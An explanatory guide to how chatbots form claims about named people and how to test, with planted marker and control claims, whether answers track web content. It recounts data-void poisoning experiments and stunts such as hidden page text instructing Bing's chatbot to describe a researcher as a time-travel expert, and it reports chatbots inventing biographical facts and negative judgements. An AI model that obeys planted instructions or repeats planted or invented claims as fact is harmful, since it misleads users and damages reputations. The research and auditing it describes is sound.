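# Testing whether a chatbot's answers about a named person follow the claims made about that person on the web

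## How a chatbot comes to say something about a person

A chatbot is a program that answers questions with text from a large language model, a statistical model trained on a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are well-known examples. People use them to look up other people, such as a job candidate, the author of an article or a new landlord. The reply tends to read like a short encyclopedia entry whatever its source. It may be based on web pages the chatbot fetched a few seconds earlier, text used to train the model a year or more ago, or something the user typed, or it may have no source at all.

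A claim here is a statement about a named person that a tester can look for in a chatbot's answer. Suppose an imaginary translator, Tilda Orrick, lists a translation prize from 2025 on her own website. "Orrick won a translation prize in 2025" is a claim. It is also self-authored, which means that the person it describes published it or caused someone else to publish it, for instance by sending a biography to a festival, whether or not it is true.

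### From the question to the answer

When someone types "Who is Tilda Orrick?", the model first outputs either an answer or a request to a search tool. Retrieval, which means fetching web text at the time of the question and giving it to the model, happens only if the model requests a search. Anthropic tells developers that its model Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may similarly search on its own when a question would benefit from current information.

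Chatbots differ widely in how often they search the web before answering. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. The researchers had left out prompts with personal information, so the rates for questions about private people could be different. Part of the difference between models comes from the instructions that a company puts before the user's question. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions of GPT-5.3-chat, the number of prompts it searched on fell from 634 to 478. Giving GPT-5.3-chat the instructions of o4-mini raised its number only from 140 to 169, so the models themselves account for most of the gap between the two.

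Whether a chatbot searches the web also depends on how the question is worded. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) put two sets of 200 questions to several 2025 models, one set on common knowledge and one on news from after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on over 90% of the news questions and 1% of the common-knowledge questions. But many of the news questions contained a year or a word like "recent". On news questions without such a cue, the two models' score for searching when needed fell from about 0.84 to under 0.6, out of 1. Because it contains a time word, "What has Tilda Orrick done recently?" may well trigger a search where "Who is Tilda Orrick?" would not, though the study didn't test this pair.

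When the model does search, it rarely uses the user's sentence unchanged. In 171,264 conversations that 613 users donated to Amani and colleagues, the queries were almost always under 15 words and drew on the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. A typical prompt led to several queries, and the later ones included terms from the earlier results and were more specific about dates, places and names. So if the first search returns Orrick's website, the second query may be "Tilda Orrick translation prize 2025", using terms from her own page. OpenAI says ChatGPT may also use saved memories about the user when it rewrites a query, so two people who type the same question can set off different searches.

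The search engine returns a ranked list. In Anthropic's tool, each result contains the page's address, its title, an indication of when the site last updated it, and its content in encrypted form. Other tools first give the model a snippet, a few lines from the page, and fetch the full text only if the model requests it. A page can appear in the list only if a machine can read it. OpenAI requires a site to allow its crawler, the program that collects pages, and even then doesn't guarantee any particular ranking. Accessible web text is therefore any text that a search tool or a training crawler can read, whether or not people usually see it, including a forgotten festival programme in PDF.

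How much of this material comes back, and how much of it the reader can trace, varies a good deal between products. These are the averages that Amani and colleagues found in the donated conversations:

| Chatbot | Queries per prompt | Results per prompt | Share of results cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 43 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 1.8 | 17 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 4.6 | 41 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 14 | 34.1% |

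The engines also favour different sites. Reddit and YouTube lead the results for ChatGPT and Grok but do not appear in Claude's, so an interview that Orrick gave on YouTube could reach one chatbot but not another.

Finally, the model writes an answer from the fetched text and attaches links. Amani and colleagues broke answers into single claims and checked each one against the pages. The adjacent citation supported between 30% and 46% of the claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% were supported only by pages that the search had returned but the answer didn't cite. Some 15% to 20% or more had no support in any page the researchers could find in the search record. These claims were also the least accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

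A citation is fairly weak evidence of where a chatbot got a claim. The linked page may not contain the claim (OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect). Or the page may contain it, but the model had already learned it in training and would have written it anyway.

### Answers that owe nothing to a search

Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts its training text better. This creates stored associations, which are links in the weights between names and facts that the model can produce without searching. Each model has a training cut-off, the date after which no text entered its training data. A model with a 2024 cut-off cannot have a stored association between Orrick and her 2025 prize, even if many web pages now mention it.

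A reader can't tell from a chatbot's prose which associations it learned in training and which it made up. The software developer Simon Willison likes to ask new models for a conference biography of himself, to see how much they picked up in training. Olmo 3, an open model, correctly connected him with his data tool Datasette, but in the same passage it falsely described him as a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and an employee of Anthropic.

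The conversation itself can also supply the answer. If the user writes "I'm meeting Tilda Orrick, the prize-winning translator", the reply is likely to mention the prize. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025), an essay on chatbots in medicine, points out that what a chatbot picks up this way does not change its weights, so it is lost when the chat ends and does not reach the next user. Account memory is a partial exception, since it carries notes from one chat to the next for the same user. If Orrick tells ChatGPT about her prize in March, it may repeat this when she asks in June who she is, which makes her own account a poor place to test her reputation.

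A chatbot may also invent what it says about a person. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots, without search, for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different wrong titles. They attribute such answers to the incentives created by testing. Most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally well-informed one that sometimes answers "I don't know".

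Models do sometimes decline to answer, and there is some evidence on how. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, that produces a refusal by default. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates features that suppress the refusal, and the model answers. The model declines to answer about "Michael Batkin", a made-up name, but when the researchers switched on the "known answer" features by hand, it stated quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen without intervention when the model recognises a name but has nothing else stored about the person.

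### Why little-known people are different

If that mechanism is general, a chatbot may be less likely to invent claims about people with no public presence than about people whose names appear in programmes and author lists but hardly anywhere else. Evidence from one small model cannot establish that the mechanism is general.

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about thousands of people and things without search, and gave credit only for a correct, specific fact that the model could not have guessed from the question. Every model recognised the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. The average recognition rate was 0.40 for working researchers, 0.12 for gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and close to zero for fictional people. Kalai and colleagues give a statistical reason to expect errors about the people models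 recognise least. Most facts about most people appear in the training text once or never, and if a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, their theory predicts that a model that has completed only its first stage of training will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

In *MonperrusBench*, the computer scientist Martin Monperrus (2026), who describes himself as not widely known, checked by hand the biographies that about thirty models wrote of him. Thirteen models made no errors. Others gave him wrong universities, a wrong birth year and awards he never received. One Qwen model replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name, and he accepts this as correct.

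With search switched on, the engine has thousands of pages to choose from for a head of state, most of them by other people. For Orrick it may find six: her website, two festival biographies that she wrote, a publisher's page based on her own text, a profile on a networking site and a podcast. An answer that cites four of these looks well supported, even though all four trace back to one person. When little or no reliable text exists for a query (a "data void"), a single page can shape the answer, as Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) found with fabricated topics in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*.

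A public transcript is a published record of speech or chat, such as an interview, a podcast or a shared chatbot conversation. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) discusses an early and famous case, the two-hour exchange with Bing's chatbot that the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose published in full in February 2023. When Orrick mentions her prize to a podcast host and the transcript goes online, her self-authored claim appears on somebody else's site, along with whatever the host replied about how brilliant she is.

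### Following the web and being right

Suppose Orrick's website is the only page with the prize on it. The answer to "Who is Tilda Orrick?" can then stand in four relations to the web text:

1. It repeats the claim: "Orrick is a translator who won a prize in 2025."
2. It repeats the claim with a caveat: "According to her own website, Orrick won a prize in 2025."
3. It contradicts the claim: "Orrick has not won any prizes."
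4. It contains something that is on no page: "Orrick studied in Leiden."

When a chatbot repeats a claim, whether it adds a short caveat is most of what the reader has to judge the claim by. Chatbots often leave the caveat out. In tests by Guerra and colleagues, where every planted page was fabricated, answers included a warning in only 26.8% of the cases where they used or cited the planted content.

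Statements that no web page supports can be more damaging than a wrong university town. *AI Gossip* (2025) describes how friends and colleagues of Roose asked various chatbots about him. The answers began with common knowledge, that he is a well-known reporter at the *New York Times*, then made baseless negative judgements about him. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, report that a clickbait site attributed a quotation about robots and emotions to Reuben Binns, "professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Cambridge". Binns works at Oxford and does not recall speaking to the site. A language model apparently wrote the quotation. Once it was on a public page, a search tool could fetch it, and a chatbot that repeated it could cite a real source.

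None of the four relations determines whether the answer is true. If Orrick invented her prize, an answer that plainly repeats the claim that she won it is false, and one that contradicts the claim is true. Truth depends on the facts, whereas tracking is about how answers depend on the web. A chatbot's answers track a claim if they assert it more often when it is on the web than when it is not, and do so because it is there.

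A chatbot's answer can agree with its sources in every detail and still be false, because the sources may be disinformation. For this reason, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, rated the credibility of the sites that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Qwen Chat cited and separately checked whether those sites supported the answers. A measure of support alone would give such a false answer the highest score.

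An answer can also be correct without depending on anything the web says about the person. This hardly ever happens with birthdays, since, as Kalai and colleagues note, each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one. Other facts are much easier to guess. A guess that a literary translator has a degree in languages will often be correct, and if Orrick's website lists such a degree, the guess will look exactly like retrieval. Agreement between models doesn't rule out guessing. Three of the models that Monperrus tested, from two different companies, credited him with the same European Research Council award, which he does not have. The award is a plausible guess for a successful computer scientist in Europe, so the three models could have produced it without drawing on the same page.

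So one answer, however accurate, cannot show that a chatbot's answers follow the claims on the web. That takes a comparison between answers given with the claim on the web and answers given without it, and how quickly the answers can change depends on whether the chatbot gets the claim from search or from training. A search tool can pick up Orrick's prize within days of her posting it, and lose it soon after she takes the page down. A model that learned the claim in training will keep repeating it after the page is gone, for as long as anyone uses that model.

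## Designing a test for one named person

The thing to measure is the difference that publication makes. For any claim about Orrick, it is the probability that a chatbot's answer asserts the claim when the claim is on the web, minus the probability that the answer asserts it when the claim is not:

tracking effect = P(answer asserts claim | published) − P(answer asserts claim | not published)

An effect of 1 means that the chatbot always asserts the claim when the claim is online and never otherwise. An effect of 0 means that publication makes no difference, even if every answer contains the claim. Suppose a chatbot guesses 70% of the time that Orrick, a literary translator, has a languages degree, and asserts it 75% of the time once her website lists one. Three in four answers then agree with her website, but the tracking effect is only 0.05.

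A single answer can't show how much the claims on the web changed what the chatbot says, because it gives evidence only about how likely that answer is with the claims online, not how likely it would be without them. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes the same obstacle for writers who want to prove that a company trained a model on their text. The proof depends on how the model would have behaved without the text, and an outsider cannot retrain a large commercial model to find out.

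One answer is also a poor estimate of either probability, because the next answer may be different. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, calls a response "one draw from a distribution". Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, put the same consumer questions to four AI search engines up to ten times. On average, two runs less than 24 hours apart shared only 32% to 43% of the sources that either one cited. Runs on consecutive days overlapped about as much (34% to 42%), so most of the variation probably came from randomness in the systems rather than changes on the web.

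Chatbots have repeated planted claims about hot-dog eating and a card game. A single repetition of a claim that odd shows that planted text can end up in a chatbot's answers, but not how often this happens.

### Choosing the claims

The tester begins by listing every claim about Orrick in accessible web text, with its web address, date and author. The list would show that Orrick wrote nearly all of the claims herself. The dates show which claims are newer than a model's training cut-off. Some facts need several entries because, as Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, a person may have several employers, homes or languages, and old values stay in circulation. An answer that names Orrick's former publisher is out of date, which is a different error from invention.

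Next come new claims, written in pairs. One of each pair will become a marker claim, a distinctive invention that could have come only from the text in which the tester planted it. The other will be a control claim, which is just as plausible but which nobody publishes. How often answers assert the control claims shows how often the chatbot arrives at such things by guessing. For Orrick, the pairs might look like this:

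| Subject | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | She owns 212 old railway timetables | She owns 187 old harbour charts |
| Work habit | She drafts in green ink | She drafts standing at a lectern |
| Pastime | She built a model of a Porto tram | She built a model of a Bergen funicular |

A coin toss for each pair decides which claim goes online. If Orrick chose, she would probably pick the claims that sound most like her, and a model might guess those without seeing them online. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) describes a similar framework in which researchers draw random strings, insert some into a model's training data and withhold others for comparison.

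Drawing the claim at random also limits false alarms. Suppose a tester draws one claim from a hundred candidates, publishes it, and ranks all hundred by how strongly the model favours them. If the published claim never reached the model, the chance that it ranks first is at most 1 in 100. More generally, Zhang and colleagues prove that with *N* candidates, the chance that the drawn one ranks among the top *k* is at most *k/N*. The proof assumes that the draw was truly random and did not influence the model.

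Before publishing, the tester has to check that none of the claims is already in circulation. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, did this on ten AI search platforms. They accepted an invented topic only if fewer than 5% of the platforms (in effect, none of the ten) gave a substantive answer about it, and they also looked for their markers with ordinary web search. Even when the web has nothing about a topic, a chatbot may still make claims about it. When Guerra and colleagues asked ChatGPT about 23 of their 56 invented topics before any page was up, it denied the topic in 17 answers but connected it with something real in the other six, three of which contained unsupported claims. The test therefore needs controls as well as a check beforehand.

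Publishing a claim can also affect its control. Some researchers have compared an author's published text with her unpublished drafts, but Zhang and colleagues object that publication can change what other people write, which then enters the training data. If a blogger repeats the claim about railway timetables and calls Orrick an obsessive collector, a chatbot may start to guess the control claim, that she collects harbour charts. The two claims in a pair should therefore be similar in kind but hard to infer from each other.

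Each marker should have its own page. If all ten are on one page, a search engine will find or miss them together, so the test will have close to one independent observation instead of ten.

The test should also allow time for crawlers to find the pages and for the chatbot's answers to settle. In the study by Guerra and colleagues, Google indexed the better-placed pages within two days, but the first evidence that AI companies' crawlers had found them came ten days after launch. The researchers ran the questions daily and took their final measurements on day 25, when over 80% of the topics had the same outcome as in the previous run. A test on day three could easily have measured the speed of indexing instead of whether the answers followed the pages' claims.

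### Questions, accounts and runs

The tester fixes the questions in advance and uses the same set for markers and controls. There should be at least three types:

- A neutral question doesn't mention the claim: "Who is Tilda Orrick?"
- A leading question contains it: "Is it true that Tilda Orrick collects railway timetables?"
- An indirect question mentions the claim but leaves out the name: "Which literary translators collect railway timetables?"

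A neutral question is closest to what a stranger would type, but the answer will rarely mention green ink. A leading question brings up the subject but may also get the chatbot to agree with whatever the question contains. To account for this, a test can ask equally leading questions about the control claims, so that a chatbot that agrees to everything gets a high control rate and a small effect. It can also leave a detail out of the question. If the question mentions only railway timetables and the answer includes the number 212, the chatbot didn't get that number from the question.

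A question's wording affects both whether planted text turns up and how the chatbot presents it. When Guerra and colleagues added phrases from their planted pages to neutral questions, the share of ChatGPT answers that used, cited or listed the pages rose from 28.6% to 39.3%. Across the three chatbots they tested, 8 of the 50 answers that used or cited planted content after a neutral question included a warning, compared with 18 of 44 after a sceptical question. A test should therefore report results separately for each type of question and use several phrasings of each type. For this reason, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) used up to five paraphrases for each of 50 kinds of personal fact in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*.

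Orrick shouldn't ask the questions herself. Apart from the problem of account memory, a model that knows a little about its user tends to add unsupported details. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave twelve models three facts about a user and set them personal tasks, such as writing a dating profile. Between 35% and 49% of what the models wrote about the user was based on stereotypes or had no basis. Someone else should ask about her in the third person, from a new account with memory switched off. Guerra and colleagues turned off both of ChatGPT's memory settings and the setting that lets OpenAI train on the conversations.

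A chatbot can give different answers through its developer interface than in its app, though sending questions through the interface is faster than typing them in. Guerra and colleagues used the interface for Gemini and Perplexity after checking that its answers matched the app's. They used the website for ChatGPT because the interface's answers didn't match.

Each question then goes to several chatbots many times over several days. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) used two sampling schedules that would suit this kind of test. It collected its main samples once a day for nine days and a second set every ten minutes for about four hours. Few of the cited pages would change in four hours, so differences between answers in the second set reflected the system's own randomness.

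A developer interface may also let the tester lower the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it. Doing so makes the answers more uniform, but they come from a differently configured system, and the differences between questions can grow. In one of his examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the smallest variance a tester can reach by repeating questions.

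### Coding the answers

A coder reads each answer and gives each claim one of four codes:

| Code | Example |
|---|---|
| Asserted | "Orrick owns 212 railway timetables." |
| Attributed | "According to her website, Orrick owns 212 railway timetables." |
| Doubted | "One page mentions a timetable collection, but I could not confirm it." |
| Absent | The answer doesn't mention the claim. |

A flat denial counts as "doubted". The repeat rate is the share of runs coded "asserted", because those answers present the claim to the reader as fact. The share coded "attributed" belongs in its own column, because a chatbot that moves from asserting a claim to attributing it has become more useful to its readers without losing any information.

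Counting links would be easier than counting claims, but it would be misleading. Liu and colleagues tracked both for their posts about an invented product. From the day a platform first cited the posts, on average 36.4% of its answers linked to at least one of them, but only 4.7% contained any of the posts' distinctive claims.

The coder should not know which claims are markers. The researcher should therefore shuffle the answers and remove the links, since a link to a planted page would reveal the marker. Two coders are better than one, and they need a rule for disagreements. Liu and colleagues counted an unresolved case as "already known" before publication and as "no marker" after it, and both choices make the test less likely to find an effect.

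When there are thousands of answers, testers usually have another language model code them. These models, known as judges, make mistakes. Guerra and colleagues tried four judges on 38 answers, three of which used planted content without citing it. Two of the judges, Sonar Pro and Claude, each missed one of those three answers and wrongly flagged three others. The researchers then had a person check every positive result from the judge they chose. Sun and colleagues had a person sort 400 claims into four categories without seeing their judge's verdicts, and the person and the judge agreed on 89.8% of the claims.

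A judge that makes errors at the same rates for markers and controls shrinks the measured effect but cannot create one. If it detects 90% of real assertions and wrongly reports one in 5% of answers that contain none, it multiplies the effect by 0.90 − 0.05, so a true 0.54 becomes 0.46. Unequal error rates are more dangerous because they can create a false effect. Guerra and colleagues gave their judge the relevant passage of the planted page for reference, which is sensible when every claim has a page. In a test where the controls have no page, this might make the judge more likely to recognise markers than controls. The tester can prevent this by writing a page for each control claim as well, giving it to the judge, and never putting it online.

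### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose Orrick's test had ten pairs, with 20 runs for each claim, or 400 runs in all. The ten published claims have a mean repeat rate of 0.58 (standard deviation 0.30 across claims), and the ten controls have a mean of 0.04 (standard deviation 0.05). The estimated tracking effect is 0.58 − 0.04 = 0.54.

How precise is that? The right calculation treats each claim's repeat rate as one observation, so there are ten in each group:

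standard error = √(0.30²/10 + 0.05²/10) = √(0.00900 + 0.00025) ≈ 0.096

The tempting calculation treats every run as a separate observation, so there are 200 in each group:

standard error = √(0.58 × 0.42/200 + 0.04 × 0.96/200) = √(0.00122 + 0.00019) ≈ 0.038

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from 0.35 to 0.73 on the first calculation and from 0.47 to 0.61 on the second. The second interval is far too narrow because the twenty answers about the green ink all depend on the same page. If the search engine ranks that page well, most of them will mention green ink, and after the first few runs we learn little more from the others about how chatbots treat Orrick's claims in general. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers for this reason. In one reading test where several questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, compared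 with about two and a half times here.

The "design effect" measures this loss. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing models for cultural values, gives it as 1 + ρ(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of answers per claim and ρ measures how alike the answers about one claim are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For Orrick's published claims, the variance is about 7.4 times what independent runs would give, which makes ρ about 0.34. Her 200 runs therefore give about as much information as 27 independent ones. This invented value of ρ isn't extreme. Guerra and colleagues found that differences between topics accounted for 37% of the variation their model left unexplained, though they measured it on a different scale.

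More runs would therefore help very little. With unlimited runs per claim, Orrick's standard error would fall only from 0.096 to about 0.091, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only ten claims. Spreading the same 400 runs over 40 pairs, with five runs per claim, would reduce it to about 0.055, assuming the new claims behaved like the old ones. However, the tester may not be able to think of the 80 harmless and unguessable claims about a translator that this would require.

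The number of claims also limits how small an effect the test can find. With standard deviations like Orrick's, a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 needs about 19 pairs. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for comparing language models. The library does this kind of planning and estimates uncertainty by resampling whole clusters of related answers.

Ten pairs may also be too few for the formula. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on the normal distribution when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. Using the *t* distribution, which allows for small samples, widens Orrick's interval to between 0.32 and 0.76. The coin tosses allow a check that assumes no particular distribution. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible outcomes. If the published claim has the higher repeat rate in all ten pairs, and publication made no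 difference, only one of those outcomes would have produced so large a gap.

Published studies do not always count this way. Liu and colleagues tested ten further invented topics on all ten platforms for a week. Their planted posts were cited in 32.4% of 2,100 answers, with an interval of 30.4% to 34.4%. That interval treats the answers as independent, but one topic got no citations on any platform and another got them on eight. When the researchers counted topics instead, nine of the ten showed some sign of the planted text, with an interval of 59.6% to 98.2%. The two intervals describe different quantities, but the second gives a better idea of the uncertainty in generalizing from ten topics to a new one.

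### Namesakes, updates and publicity

A chatbot makes a namesake error when it attaches a true claim about one person to another person with the same or a similar name. If there is another Tilda Orrick, say a dentist in Leeds, answers may mix the two up. The tester can add context, as in "Tilda Orrick, the translator", but Staufer and colleagues warn that added context can steer a model towards stereotypes. The context should at least be identical in every question. Markers make mix-ups easier to spot, because an answer that describes a dentist with 212 railway timetables has clearly combined the two people. A control claim that is true of the dentist would spoil its pair, so the tester should look up namesakes before writing any claims.

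Companies also change their models without announcing it. If the tester asks about all the markers in week one and all the controls in week two, an update in between can look like a tracking effect or hide one. If the tester asks about both on the same day, in mixed order, an update affects them equally. Staufer and colleagues recommend recording the prompt, model, version and time of every call. With these records, the tester can at least see afterwards that the answers shifted on a particular date.

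The test itself can also leak control claims. If Orrick mentions the harbour charts while describing the experiment to a podcast host, that control claim is now in a public transcript. Leading questions carry a smaller risk, since they put control claims into conversations that a company might later use for training. The list of controls should stay private until the last run. To prove later that the list existed from the start, the tester can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that matches only that exact text and reveals none of it. *User First Intelligence* (2026), a study of how search engines and AI answers treat one provider's pages, dated an amendment to its plan by anchoring it in the Bitcoin blockchain.

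### When nothing may be planted

Often the tester can't plant claims, because the person refuses or because the tester is a journalist examining a politician. The tester can still measure how often answers repeat claims already online, and compare that with how often they repeat invented control claims that are never published. Asking about people who don't exist gives another baseline. If a chatbot repeats the online claims about Orrick in 58% of runs and the invented ones in 4%, it isn't merely agreeing with whatever the question suggests.

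But her real claims were not chosen at random to go online. They are there because they are true, or typical of translators, or because Orrick thought them worth mentioning, and any of these could make a model more likely to produce them. Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to studies that compare texts from a model's training data with texts written later, since the two sets differ in much more than whether the model was trained on them. In *User First Intelligence*, all 372 geographic codes received a page, so there was nothing unpublished to compare them with, and the paper "claims no test of whether publishing a page did anything".

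Staufer and colleagues list four ways a model can arrive at a correct statement about someone: memorising a record, inferring the fact from context, combining indirect clues, and relying on what is common in the population. Because the answer looks the same in all four cases, observational evidence is strongest for claims that are hard to guess. A model has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of guessing a full date of birth, so a correct one suggests that the date was in its training data. Switching search off can help to show how a claim reached the answers, but not whether it would have appeared there without the page.

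Changes that happen anyway are more informative. If Orrick takes the prize off her website for her own reasons, the tester can compare answers before and after, and use claims on her unchanged pages to check whether the model was also updated that week. The answers may take days to change. Liu and colleagues deleted all their test posts after day 11, and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, was still citing some of them when measurements ended on day 15. A tester who looked only during those four days might have concluded that the posts had never affected its answers.

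### The ethics of planting claims

Neither of the two planting studies experimented on a named living person. Guerra and colleagues used fictional people and checked that the names didn't belong to anyone real. Liu and colleagues ruled out impersonating real people and avoided medicine, finance, elections, public safety and vulnerable groups. A test on Orrick goes further than either study, so it needs her informed consent, including to the possibility that some of the claims will never disappear.

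Orrick's consent doesn't cover other people who might rely on the planted claims. A publisher deciding whether to hire her might read the planted pages, or a chatbot's summary of them. The claims should leave out third parties and give nobody a reason to act on them. An invented prize would be a good marker, but it could influence the publisher's decision and would also involve the body that awards it. A claim about railway timetables is unlikely to affect whether she is hired. The test can avoid falsehood altogether by using trivial true facts that Orrick has never told anyone online and publishing a randomly chosen half of them. However, a true fact is more likely to have leaked somewhere already.

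A label reading "this page is part of an experiment" would protect readers, but a chatbot might repeat the label along with the claim, and the test would then measure how chatbots treat labelled pages. Researchers usually compromise by keeping the pages obscure and harmless during the test and cleaning up afterwards. Liu and colleagues logged every post with its address and date, and deleted the posts from their own accounts within four weeks of the end of each phase. They put a visible notice on any post they could still edit, watched for people resharing the posts, and later asked all ten platforms about the topics again. They could only request the deletion of 13 posts they had paid a marketing firm to publish, and record which ones stayed up.

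Caches and archives may keep copies of a page after its author deletes it, and the test's own publications may also preserve the text. Guerra and colleagues took their sites offline, but their paper describes all 56 invented claims and they have released the collection for other researchers. Those publications present the claims with an explanation, but a training crawler that visited during the experiment would have collected them without one. If a company uses separate crawlers for search and training, a tester interested only in search can block the training crawler from the start.

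## Claims planted on web pages and repeated by search-based answers

Before anyone ran a controlled study, a few people tested chatbots by planting claims about themselves. They didn't need anyone else's consent, and they could be certain the claims were false.

In March 2023 Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, used text hidden from human visitors on his web page to tell Bing's chatbot to mention that he was a time travel expert, and the chatbot did. The journalist Kevin Roose later hid a similar note on his own site. Riedl's result shows that the chatbot followed an instruction on a page, but not whether it would have repeated the claim if he had simply written it into his biography. To test that, he would have needed a second page that stated the claim without the instruction.

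In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website that ranked the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs, with himself first. He based the ranking on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. He also listed a few invented reporters and some real ones who had given permission. Less than 24 hours later, Google was repeating the page's claims in its Gemini app and in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. ChatGPT repeated them too, but Claude didn't. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), reprints part of Germain's account.

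Some answers noted that the page might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying that it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously. This test can't show whether the added line caused the change, because answers vary from run to run and he had no unedited copy of the page for comparison.

The chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching, because a company can't train a model on a new page and release it within a day. Schneier's title, however, describes the stunt as poisoning training data.

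The answers changed after the story was published. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's AI Overview now said no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. After more prodding, it referred to a "misinformation case" about a journalist without naming him. ChatGPT did name Germain when the reporter asked for real data, but said the championship claim came from a single misleading or humorous source. On the day of Schneier's post, a reader pasted in an answer from Grok that called Germain the "self-proclaimed" champion and explained the hoax. An outsider can't tell whether the answers had again followed the web, where news stories about the hoax now outnumbered the original page, or whether the companies had intervened.

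Germain's test did not include an equally silly claim kept offline for comparison. Gizmodo came across a rough substitute when it first asked ChatGPT for the best hot-dog-eating tech reporter. The chatbot offered a hypothetical podium of Kara Swisher, Casey Newton and Nilay Patel, all among the best-known names in tech journalism. If ChatGPT guesses by choosing well-known names, it is unlikely to have named Germain by guessing.

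Ron Stoner, who writes about computer security, falsely claimed to be world champion of 6 Nimmt!, a real card game that has no world championship as far as he knows. He set up a website with a press release about his supposed victory in Munich in January 2025, and added a paragraph to the game's Wikipedia article that cited the website. Then he asked several chatbots who the world champion was, and more than one named him. Stoner wrote both the press release and the Wikipedia paragraph, but they look like two sources that agree to a reader or a model.

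Nobody would guess Stoner's name, so the claim must have come from his text, either through search or through training. Training is possible because the Wikipedia paragraph had been up since early 2025 and he published his account in 2026. He didn't ask the same question with search switched off, which could have separated the two routes. He also didn't test the website without the Wikipedia edit. That comparison would be the most useful, because his explanation of why the trick worked depends on the two together. The Wikipedia paragraph was gone within minutes of his post.

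### One page and nothing else to find

Guerra and colleagues tested this kind of stunt in an experiment on data voids. They wrote 90 short invented claims and discarded any that seemed risky or concerned something the web already covered, which left 56. They gave each remaining claim a single web page of 700 to 1,000 words. One page explained why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red and credited the finding to a fictitious Professor Benji Nato.

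The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which gave 504 answers. Planted material appeared in 156 of them, or 31%. Of those, 144 used the content and linked to the page, five used the content without a link, and seven listed the link without using the content.

Where the page stood on the web mattered far more than anything else:

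| Site that held the page | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established site, over six years old | 47 of 60 | 23 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
| New site that the researchers had submitted to Google | 9 of 63 | 27 of 63 | 19 of 63 |
| New site left for crawlers to find | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

The 31% is therefore an average across the mix of sites the researchers chose. It would have been about 56% if every page had been on the established site, and zero if every page had been on sites that nobody had submitted. The table also suggests that the age of the site mattered much more for Gemini than for ChatGPT. Someone like Orrick, whose website has been up for years, is already in the top row without any special effort.

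Guerra and colleagues had no set of unpublished control claims, but the 15 pages in the bottom row served nearly the same purpose, since the chatbots never found them. None of the invented details turned up in 135 answers about them, so guessing is unlikely to have produced many of the 156 appearances elsewhere.

Other factors mattered less. The researchers expected certain features of a page's writing to make chatbots more likely to use it, but they detected no effect. The choice of chatbot and the tone of the question had no clear effect either, although the sample was too small to rule out modest ones. The kind of claim did matter, with claims tied to a recent event most likely to appear and claims that came up through loaded, conspiratorial questions least likely. The researchers suspect that loaded questions make chatbots more cautious, but the experiment can't confirm it.

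The researchers also informally tested one topic that the press had covered heavily. They attached a nonsensical claim about an acrylic-nails company to the Epstein files, and the claim appeared in one of nine answers. A single topic is weak evidence, but it's the only evidence in the study about planted claims that have to compete with a lot of other text, as a claim about a famous person would.

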